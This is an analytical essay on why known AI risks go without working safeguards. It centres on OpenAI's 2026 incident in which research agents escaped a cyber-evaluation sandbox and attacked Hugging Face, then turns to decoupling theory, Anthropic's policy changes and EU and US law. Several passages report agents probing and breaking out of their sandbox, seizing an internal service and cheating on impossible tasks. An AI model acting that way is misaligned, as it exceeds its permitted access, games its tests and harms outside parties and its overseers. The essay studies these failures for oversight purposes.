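OpenAI acted quickly after the shared service failed. On 5 and 6 July it rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of the service that agents had abused and restricted the requests they could make. It also reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again.

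The fixes closed the route that responders had found, and OpenAI could have produced configuration records to prove that they were in place. But the risk was that agents could get out through the shared service by any route, and OpenAI describes no test of that before the evaluations resumed. Staff could have run a few of the same persistent agents against the rebuilt service, on a network with no path to the real internet, and watched what they tried.

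One early sign was encouraging. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI does not say that anyone relied on this result, and it would have been weak evidence. By the formula for clean samples, three failures in three random attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%:

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Even that figure is too generous, because the agents were looking for a method that worked rather than repeating the same attempt at random.

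OpenAI's fixes also changed the service but not the model, so they did not address what the model had learned. The research model had been in training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during one run. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding this way. The agents that used the rebuilt service in July had therefore already practiced such probing.

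The test itself gave them a reason to cheat. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI used, and its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents also spent longer on hard tasks, so the effect of difficulty may have come partly from the extra time to explore. Removing the doubtful tasks would probably have led fewer agents to look for a way out, though it would not have strengthened the sandbox.

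OpenAI now plans to have its own models regularly attack its research environments to check that the protections still hold. These tests would provide the kind of evidence it lacked on 7 July. The September escape shows why the checks have to be continuous. OpenAI had hardened its systems by then, but it acknowledged that the new safeguards had failed to keep a model off the internet. According to DT Next, a later review also found other cases of unauthorised access that nobody had detected.

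### What staff had warned about

The dates in OpenAI's report begin in spring 2026, but some employees had already raised concerns about how the company tested its models. In a *New York Times* article that DT Next republished, two employees said they had emailed senior executives months before the attack to warn that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result. Two employees also said that workers had raised such concerns for months, and that the company either dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

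Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it was still improving its security practices and recognised "a need to move faster". He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

The *Times* reporters saw the messages, which makes this better evidence than the employees' recollections alone. But the employees spoke anonymously and the article quotes little of what they wrote, so readers cannot tell how specific the warnings were. The newspaper also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. If the account is accurate, someone at OpenAI had identified a weakness in monitoring and told people with the power to fix it. The account does not show that anyone foresaw hundreds of agents attacking another company.

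A *Financial Times* report, which The Stack quotes, comes closer to that. OpenAI had reportedly been warned that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident, after earlier tests showed that models could escape their environments and attempt real damage.

The employees had complained about monitoring during tests, and OpenAI now believes that better monitoring would have given it more than a day's notice. The company had the technical means to reduce the risk, or nearly had them, but had not applied them to the work that needed them.

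### How clear were the signals at the time?

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. OpenAI writes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". A large AI company sees a lot of odd behaviour from its models, and most of it leads to nothing serious. One of METR's investigators, whose job is to investigate such behaviour, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled that a member of his security team had never seen anything like it, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

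The argument has some force, because the right choice was not obvious from the alert alone. Suppose that OpenAI's responders receive 200 alerts a year like the one on 27 June, and that one of them precedes a serious breach. A responder who let the evaluation continue each time would be right 199 times out of 200, and a rule to pause for a day after every alert would mean 200 days of paused evaluations for each breach it prevented. The rule might still be worth having, because breaches are expensive. After the attack, Infobae reports, OpenAI moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work.

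With each date, it becomes harder to argue that the risk was clear only in hindsight. In May, one team saw agents using the internet without permission, which may have looked like a configuration problem. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network. On 5 July, they found unauthorised accounts and evidence that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. A serious compromise had already happened inside OpenAI, yet the company resumed cyber evaluations two days later. It could reasonably have failed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but by then it had good reason to doubt that the sandbox would hold.

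Altman called the incident a complete mistake. He also defended OpenAI's practice of releasing systems gradually, arguing that some risks appear only when a product is used in the real world. That argument is fair for a limited release with safeguards switched on, but it is less persuasive here because the research model was in a test that was supposed to have no contact with the outside world. California, by contrast, alleges in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI disputes the allegation, which remains unproven.

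### Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Tests by developers other than OpenAI also reached real systems. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real-world systems in testing before release. DT Next reports that Google made a similar disclosure and that none of the three companies knew of the attacks while they were happening.

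OpenAI had closed the direct route to the internet, but its agents broke out through an internal service. A misconfigured evaluation fails earlier. The developer intends to isolate the test but sets it up wrongly, so the safeguard is not in place for that run. This mistake is easier to catch. Before each evaluation, a script could try to contact a harmless outside address and block the run if it got an answer. The same script would have passed OpenAI's sandbox on 7 July, because it would not have tested the route the agents were about to find.

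Pusateri told the Associated Press that California appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The other companies' disclosures support his point that the problem is common. They also somewhat weaken the hindsight argument for any developer that tests a model from August 2026 onward, since these companies can now read about one another's failures. But a shared problem does not explain why OpenAI let the evaluation continue on 27 June, which was a decision about its own agents on its own network.

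### The Uber test car

In an older case, the safeguard depended on a person paying attention. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was still in development, so the company had put a human operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that the operator had failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

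Uber knew that operators needed supervision. It had rules against using a phone while driving, and a camera in the car recorded the operator. The NTSB found that Uber could have checked the recordings to see whether operators followed the rules, but rarely did. Months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car, which the NTSB thought had made the weak supervision worse. The NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators among the factors that contributed to the crash.

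Uber's supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, but an inspector who checked only the equipment would have found a trained operator, a written rule and a working camera. Finding the weakness would have required asking how many hours of recordings anyone had watched in the past month and what happened to operators who broke the rule. OpenAI's record on 27 June would have looked better on whether staff reviewed the evidence, because they received the alert and investigated it the same day, but they let the test continue.

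Uber had also switched off a safeguard that buyers of the same Volvo model had. It disabled the car's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Like OpenAI's decision to remove its filters, this had a technical reason, and it left the test more dependent on the safeguard that remained. In the car that hit Herzberg, that safeguard was a single operator, whom Uber rarely checked.

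## Why do known risks go without working safeguards?

Researchers, companies and their critics explain gaps like Uber's unwatched recordings in several ways, each with a different remedy. If a company adopts safeguards for show, outsiders need to inspect its practices. If deadlines leave no time for safeguards, someone has to change the consequences of a delay. If nobody knows how to build a safeguard that works, the company needs research more than discipline. And if leaving the gap was a sensible use of limited money, it may need no remedy.

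### Safeguards adopted for appearances

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because investors, regulators and the public expect to see them. A company with a risk committee looks responsible, which helps it win contracts and funding whether or not the committee affects anyone's work. Following the formal rules closely might slow the work down, so the organisation keeps the rules but lets employees work differently in practice. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It can happen without anyone lying. For example, the employee who wrote a rule may assume that the engineers follow it, while the engineers assume that it exists for the auditors.

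In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but does not follow it. This gap falls after the second of the five claims, when someone has proposed a measure but the company never put it in place, or did so on only one route. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows its policy but still misses the aim, as when a reviewer approves forty confirmation boxes without reading them. This gap falls between the fourth and fifth claims. Neither kind covers a recorded risk for which nobody proposed a measure.

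Closing the gap between rules and compliance can widen the gap between compliance and results. Frank Wijen argued this about sustainability standards in 2014, and Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) replied in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory*. Strict, uniform rules get companies to comply, but where causes are complicated and results are hard to measure, the same rules may not suit local conditions, and companies then comply without achieving much. AI safety also has complicated causes and results that are hard to measure.

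In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described audits as "rituals of verification". He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by producing records that are easy to audit. An auditor of the support agent might confirm that a deletion policy exists, that managers review it every year and that staff have signed it, without ever trying to delete a record. The Nimrod's safety case, which an adviser endorsed without reading, is a good example. Power's argument applies less to re-performance, where the auditor repeats the work.

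Safety departments can have the same trouble. Drew Rae and David Provan's *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work* (2019) distinguishes what people do in the name of safety from whether the work becomes less dangerous. It describes four kinds of safety work: talking about safety, demonstrating it to others, administering procedures, and changing the physical workplace. Only the last acts directly on the hazard. At an AI company, staff could spend months on framework documents and review meetings while an agent kept the same access to customers' data.

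These theories are hard to test because they can explain almost any gap after the event, and they do not establish that managers intended it. *Faking It or Muddling Through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local staff worked out their own responses without coordinating across the company, some gaps were deliberate and others arose unintentionally. An outsider therefore cannot infer bad faith just from finding a policy that nobody follows.

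### When admitting a risk is expensive

Pressure from competition and release dates is a more direct explanation. A safeguard takes time and money now, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen or may fall on someone else. When employees at OpenAI warned about weak monitoring of tests, executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast to meet release dates.

A strict safety policy can add to this pressure, even though it is meant to counter it. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. The policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one, and said Anthropic would pause development and release if those safeguards were not ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes what followed. He helped METR devise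 the idea of such policies, later joined Anthropic, and led the rewriting of its policy.

Karnofsky thinks the policy worked when the target was difficult but achievable. Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, when users sought help with chemical or biological weapons. Largely because of the policy, its researchers prioritized classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. Anthropic activated this level of protection, called ASL-3, in May 2025. That month it also narrowed the matching security standard, amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, according to its published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Karnofsky thinks stopping such insiders was unrealistic in the time available. That may be true, but narrowing the standard just as it took effect also made it easier to meet.

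The next thresholds would have required far more, including protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without a pause, perhaps a long one. Concluding that a model had crossed such a threshold would in effect have meant telling the company to stop. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he works there, so this assurance is weaker evidence than his admission of the pressure.

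Inconclusive tests made it easier for that pressure to influence decisions. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

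Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence for persuading others to act. Second, governments had shifted their focus toward competitiveness and growth. Third, one company could not easily meet the later requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

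The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but dropped the promise to pause. Instead, it publishes a roadmap of non-binding goals and, every three to six months, a risk report on its models, their safeguards and the remaining gaps.

Critics objected mostly to the broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, though the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned commitments, including one not to proceed if it would be dangerous.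 In a second post, thezvi called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they came to prefer the new policy. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They thought using the escape clause would tempt the company to understate the risk it was adding. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

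The disagreement is largely about whether a pause by one company would reduce risk. Karnofsky expects that less careful competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. But his account of the pressure also supports another remedy, giving the judgement about thresholds to people who have nothing to lose from the answer. Version 3.0 does this to a limited extent, since it requires outside review of risk reports only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request such reviews.

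A decision by Anthropic later that year complicated the argument from competition. On 30 November the company held back the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No written promise required it to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence about what a pause costs, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did call the delays costly. He also still rejected a full stop, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But the decision shows that a leading developer could accept at least a short delay.

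Other companies have argued about whether their rules applied at all. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three disputes:

- OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity but said that its framework's wording on the safeguards this triggered was ambiguous.
- Google relied on the risk evaluations of an earlier model for an update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.
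- xAI barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test, then a week later released one that scored 71.9%. It said the limit did not apply to a coding model.

In each case the company interpreted its own rule in a way that allowed the release, which would be expected if admitting that a rule applies hurts the company. Gallagher's examples draw on the Midas Project's tracking, which looks for broken commitments, so they do not show how often companies keep their commitments.

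### Many settings and no owner

A system can also lack a safeguard that nobody had a motive to leave out. According to Karnofsky, running the jailbreak classifiers required engineers to build them into live systems, keep them fast and cheap, and update those systems as the classifiers changed. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get partners that served Claude on other platforms to run the same classifiers. These tasks fell to teams with different managers and priorities. He thinks that without a publicly declared goal and an officer to coordinate the work, only some people would have prioritized it, and the models would have ended up easy to jailbreak.

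If each team is responsible for one task and nobody is responsible for the result, every team can finish its work while a partner's platform goes unprotected. In the support agent's case, the web application's engineers did what they were asked. The company needed one named person accountable for every wrongful deletion, however it happened.

Even a complete safeguard can decay. Configuration drift is the gradual departure of a system's settings from the ones its owner approved. An engineer switches off a filter to trace a fault and forgets to switch it back on, or a new server starts up with last year's defaults. Suppose a company has a filter running in 20 environments, and each has a 2% chance every month of losing it this way. After a year without checks, the chance that all 20 still have the filter is under 1%:

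0.98^(12 × 20) ≈ 0.008

On average, between 15 and 16 environments would still have the filter. If a script checked every environment monthly and restored the filter wherever it was missing, an average of 19.6 would have it just before each check. The filter is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from checking for it and restoring it.

Anthropic's ASL-3 plans, published in October 2024, included measures of this kind. Engineers would define all new production infrastructure in code, which lets a script compare the intended settings with the real ones, and staff would regularly audit cloud systems for misconfiguration. But these plans were non-binding and concerned production systems. The misconfigured systems that let Anthropic's models reach three outside organisations in 2026 were test systems, so drift checks limited to production would not have covered them.

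### Safeguards that nobody knows how to measure

For some risks, better management would not be enough, because researchers have not yet found a dependable safeguard. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed the literature for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and sorted the problems they found into three types. Nine of the problems concern mitigation:

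| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers lack scientific or technical consensus | 2 | How to remove a dangerous capability from a model so that it stays removed |
| AI practice does not fit established risk management | 5 | How to keep monitoring accurate as models and users change |
| People broadly agree on what to do but do not do it well | 2 | How to link incident reports to corrective action |

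Machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing knowledge from a trained model, illustrates the missing consensus. It suppresses harmful capabilities in most situations, but a determined user can often restore them with clever prompts or a little further training. A developer could truthfully report having applied it and still not know how much protection it provides. Ziosi and colleagues warn that fragile measures like this can create unjustified confidence and lead to releases that the evidence does not support.

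ISO 14971 puts inherently safe design first, and the nearest equivalent for an AI model is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. But Ziosi and colleagues found that filtering seems to work better for complex scientific knowledge than for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, so developers cannot assume that the earliest measure is the most reliable. Developers also often test a model's behaviour in short exchanges, although some harms build up over months of conversation.

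Only two of the nine problems are failures of implementation, and both concern paperwork: documentation and incident reports. This doesn't show that most missing safeguards await a scientific discovery, because the review collects open problems and is unlikely to include a well-understood measure that someone failed to apply. Its discussion of mitigation also leaves out security, which accounts for most of what went wrong at Railway and OpenAI. Outside mitigation, the review classes two much larger problems as failures of implementation: developers apply their criteria for accepting risk inconsistently, and they lack rigorous governance of decisions to use new models internally.

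### Telling the explanations apart

Several causes can operate at once, but each should leave different evidence:

| If the main cause is | One would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Appearances | Safeguards where outsiders look and gaps where they do not, with the gaps narrowing once outsiders gain access |
| The cost of delay | Gaps that cluster before releases, refused requests from staff, and disputed results that mostly favour release |
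| Scattered settings or no owner | Gaps in unimportant places as well as important ones, including where the fix is cheap, and nobody who can say whose job it was |
| Missing science | Failure by independent researchers too, even with time and money |
| A reasonable choice | A dated decision, made before any harm, that names the alternatives |

The speed of a repair can also rule out a cause. OpenAI made small virtual machines compulsory on the day it linked its agents to the attack, and Railway extended its recovery window within weeks of a customer's report, so neither company can have been waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Speed does not distinguish between the other causes, because after an accident a company can change its priorities and assign someone to the problem on the same day.

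The rest of OpenAI's record fits more than one row. The company had filters in its products but not in its research, which fits the first row, although it also had a technical reason for leaving them out. The executives' reported reply to staff fits the second. The incident leaders did not know about the message board, which suggests that nobody was clearly responsible for the risk. Internal emails and work tickets from before July would help show which cause mattered most.

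Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026, which removed the threat of a pause, provides a rough natural experiment. If that threat had been distorting the company's judgements, Anthropic should have become more willing to report high risks afterwards. An outsider could compare the conclusions of its reports from before and after the change, ideally with independent experts judging the same evidence. The comparison would be imperfect because the models also changed, and Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026.

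Karnofsky also predicted that realistic goals would get more done than daunting ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an early result. The company had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them, and it reported success in October 2026. This goal had a measurable standard, but Anthropic did the measuring. It also counted as achieved a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which it could meet just by starting them.

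### When a gap is reasonable

No company can build every safeguard on its list, and a measure that does little takes up staff time that could have gone into a better one. Karnofsky argues for getting the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". His example of the trade-off is the great effort Anthropic put, under the old policy, into limiting how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from many small, unglamorous security repairs. By November 2026 Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that there was plenty of such work to do.

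The same reasoning could justify the missing confirmation step in the support agent's programming interface. Suppose the company has ten weeks of engineering time and three options:

| Measure | Weeks needed | Losses prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Add confirmation to the programming interface | 8 | 24 |
| Let customers undo any deletion for 48 hours | 5 | 40 |
| Limit which records the agent can reach | 4 | 12 |

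The company has enough engineering time to build both the second and third measures, which would take nine weeks. Together they would prevent between 40 and 52 losses, depending on how much they overlap, while the confirmation step would prevent 24. The company would therefore be right not to build the confirmation step until more engineers became available.

Safety engineers commonly distinguish intolerable risks, which nobody may accept whatever the cost of reducing them, from risks that a company should reduce as far as is reasonably practicable. A shortage of engineers is a defence only for the second kind. If the only known safeguard against an intolerable risk does not work, the company has a good reason not to rely on it, but must still explain why it is releasing the system. It could instead restrict who uses the system, remove the dangerous function, or delay the release.

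The defence is also weaker when the harm falls on people who had no say. Ziosi and colleagues describe a practice in which a company may accept one risk if it reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. That may be fair when the same customers bear both risks, but Hugging Face gained nothing from whatever OpenAI saved by monitoring its research agents less closely than its products.

A company that relies on this defence needs a record made before the harm, because afterwards it can present almost any omission as a choice. Besides what any acceptance of risk should state, the record should describe the rejected measure, the evidence that it was ineffective or too expensive, what staff did instead, and what protects people in the meantime. A written account can also affect later decisions. Karnofsky says that after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff who discussed loosening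 a classifier or granting an exemption often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next edition.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on the claim that the company adds little to existing risk. The decision can then be traced to specific people, though the company still writes the report.

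## What does the law require a company to prove, and who answers if it cannot?

A company can change a safety policy it wrote itself, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A law can impose a duty the company did not choose and punish it for failing to meet that duty. Some AI laws require a company to show that its safeguards work, while others mainly require it to publish a plan and follow it.

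The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, from deployers, which use one. It has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, and separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier developers.

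The second column of the table interprets each text in terms of the five claims.

| Regime | Furthest claim the duty reaches | Who checks | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 17 (high-risk systems) | Measure in place, and the system meets thresholds set in advance | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body; then regulators | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
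| AI Act, Article 5 (sexual deepfakes and child abuse material) | Measure reliably prevents the harm | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Measure reduces the risk | AI Office | Duties: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Measure holds up under attack | AI Office | Published July 2025; voluntary | None of its own |
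| California's SB 53 | Measure in place, if the company's own framework promises it | State Attorney General | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | A new state office and the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Internal controls promised | Outside auditors | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |
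| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Response planned and documented | Nobody | January 2023 | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Measure in place | A certification body, if the company wants a certificate | December 2023 | None of its own |

The last three regimes are voluntary. Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company seeking a certificate must assess its risks, choose controls, justify those it leaves out and carry out its plan. If it fails to do so, it could lose the certificate but would not be fined. Governments publish similar guidance for themselves. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) gives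 departments a workbook for recording risks and "treatment actions", and warns that treatments may need changing as they become less effective.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore start selling a hiring system in November 2027 and stay outside Article 9 as long as it did not significantly change the design. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay if the standards are late again.

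### Adopting a measure and publishing a plan

Neither Article 9 nor SB 53 would cover the invented support agent. Its job is not on the EU's high-risk list. SB 53's framework duty applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only to catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But applying each law's wording to the agent shows how different the two duties are.

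The European Commission's *Article 9* would require the company to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", which its register entry does for wrongful deletion. The company would also have to adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures, so an unfinished work ticket would not be enough. Like ISO 14971, the article puts safer design first, so before adding a confirmation box, the company would have to consider whether the agent needs to be able to delete records at all.

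Article 9 also requires testing before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined in advance. Suppose the company sets a limit of one wrongful deletion per 100 requests. When the confirmation step covered 60% of deletions, the overall rate was 2.2%, so the company would fail its own test and would have to extend the step, improve it or remove some of the agent's powers.

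But the company chooses the threshold, and the same product would pass at 3%. The threshold must be appropriate to the system's purpose, which gives a regulator grounds to challenge a lax one. Each remaining risk must also be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment. It also does not require providers to compare results with the safeguard on and off, so a provider could meet its threshold without learning whether the safeguard contributed anything.

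SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must describe the developer's approach to several subjects, including assessing catastrophic risks, applying mitigations and using outsiders to test them. A duty to follow one's own plan penalises precise promises more than vague ones. Suppose the support agent's company published "We assess the risk of wrongful deletion and apply mitigations where appropriate." It could leave the programming interface unprotected and still argue that it had complied. If it had written "A person confirms every deletion", the same gap would be a violation.

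This weakness has already caused a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI, which called its framework's wording ambiguous with respect to that model, disagreed. If a law imposed the safeguard directly, the company could not rely on the ambiguity of its own document, although the law would probably contain ambiguities too.

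SB 53 does have advantages. It is already in force, and anyone can read the frameworks, whereas most of the evidence under Article 9 goes to regulators. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

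In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The final act requires developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The EU's newest prohibition goes furthest toward the fifth claim. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not sell a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. According to the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably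 prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A written policy or an ineffective filter would not satisfy that test. The rule is workable partly because the harm is narrow and fairly easy to recognise, which is much less true of manipulation or loss of control.

### Who has to check

Unless someone examines the system, a company can satisfy most of Article 9 with documents alone. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. According to the European Commission's *Article 17*, the procedures must state how often tests are run and include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. At the support agent's company, that framework would help show who was responsible for deletions by every route.

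The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes a procedure in which an outside body examines the quality system and the technical documentation, then monitors the quality system. But for most of the high-risk uses on the EU's list, including hiring and credit, the provider may assess itself. A draft European standard, prEN 18286, should make the duty in Article 17 easier to check. The law firm CMS says the standard translates that article into controls that an organisation can implement and audit. Once the EU formally adopts the standard, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

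*Article 55* requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models by attacking them, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models adequately against cyberattack. Providers may use the EU's code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a formal standard exists. The code's Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to mitigations that withstand attempts to defeat them, and to reporting to the AI Office on a model before releasing it. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

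Much of this evidence still comes from the provider. In November 2026, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote an open letter to EU leaders (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

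### The first enforcement in Europe

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. In October the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. With the last question, the Commission came closest to asking whether new safeguards are in force.

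The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*. Early in December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a fine, although some headlines had already announced an investigation.

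Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", but Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act applies if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

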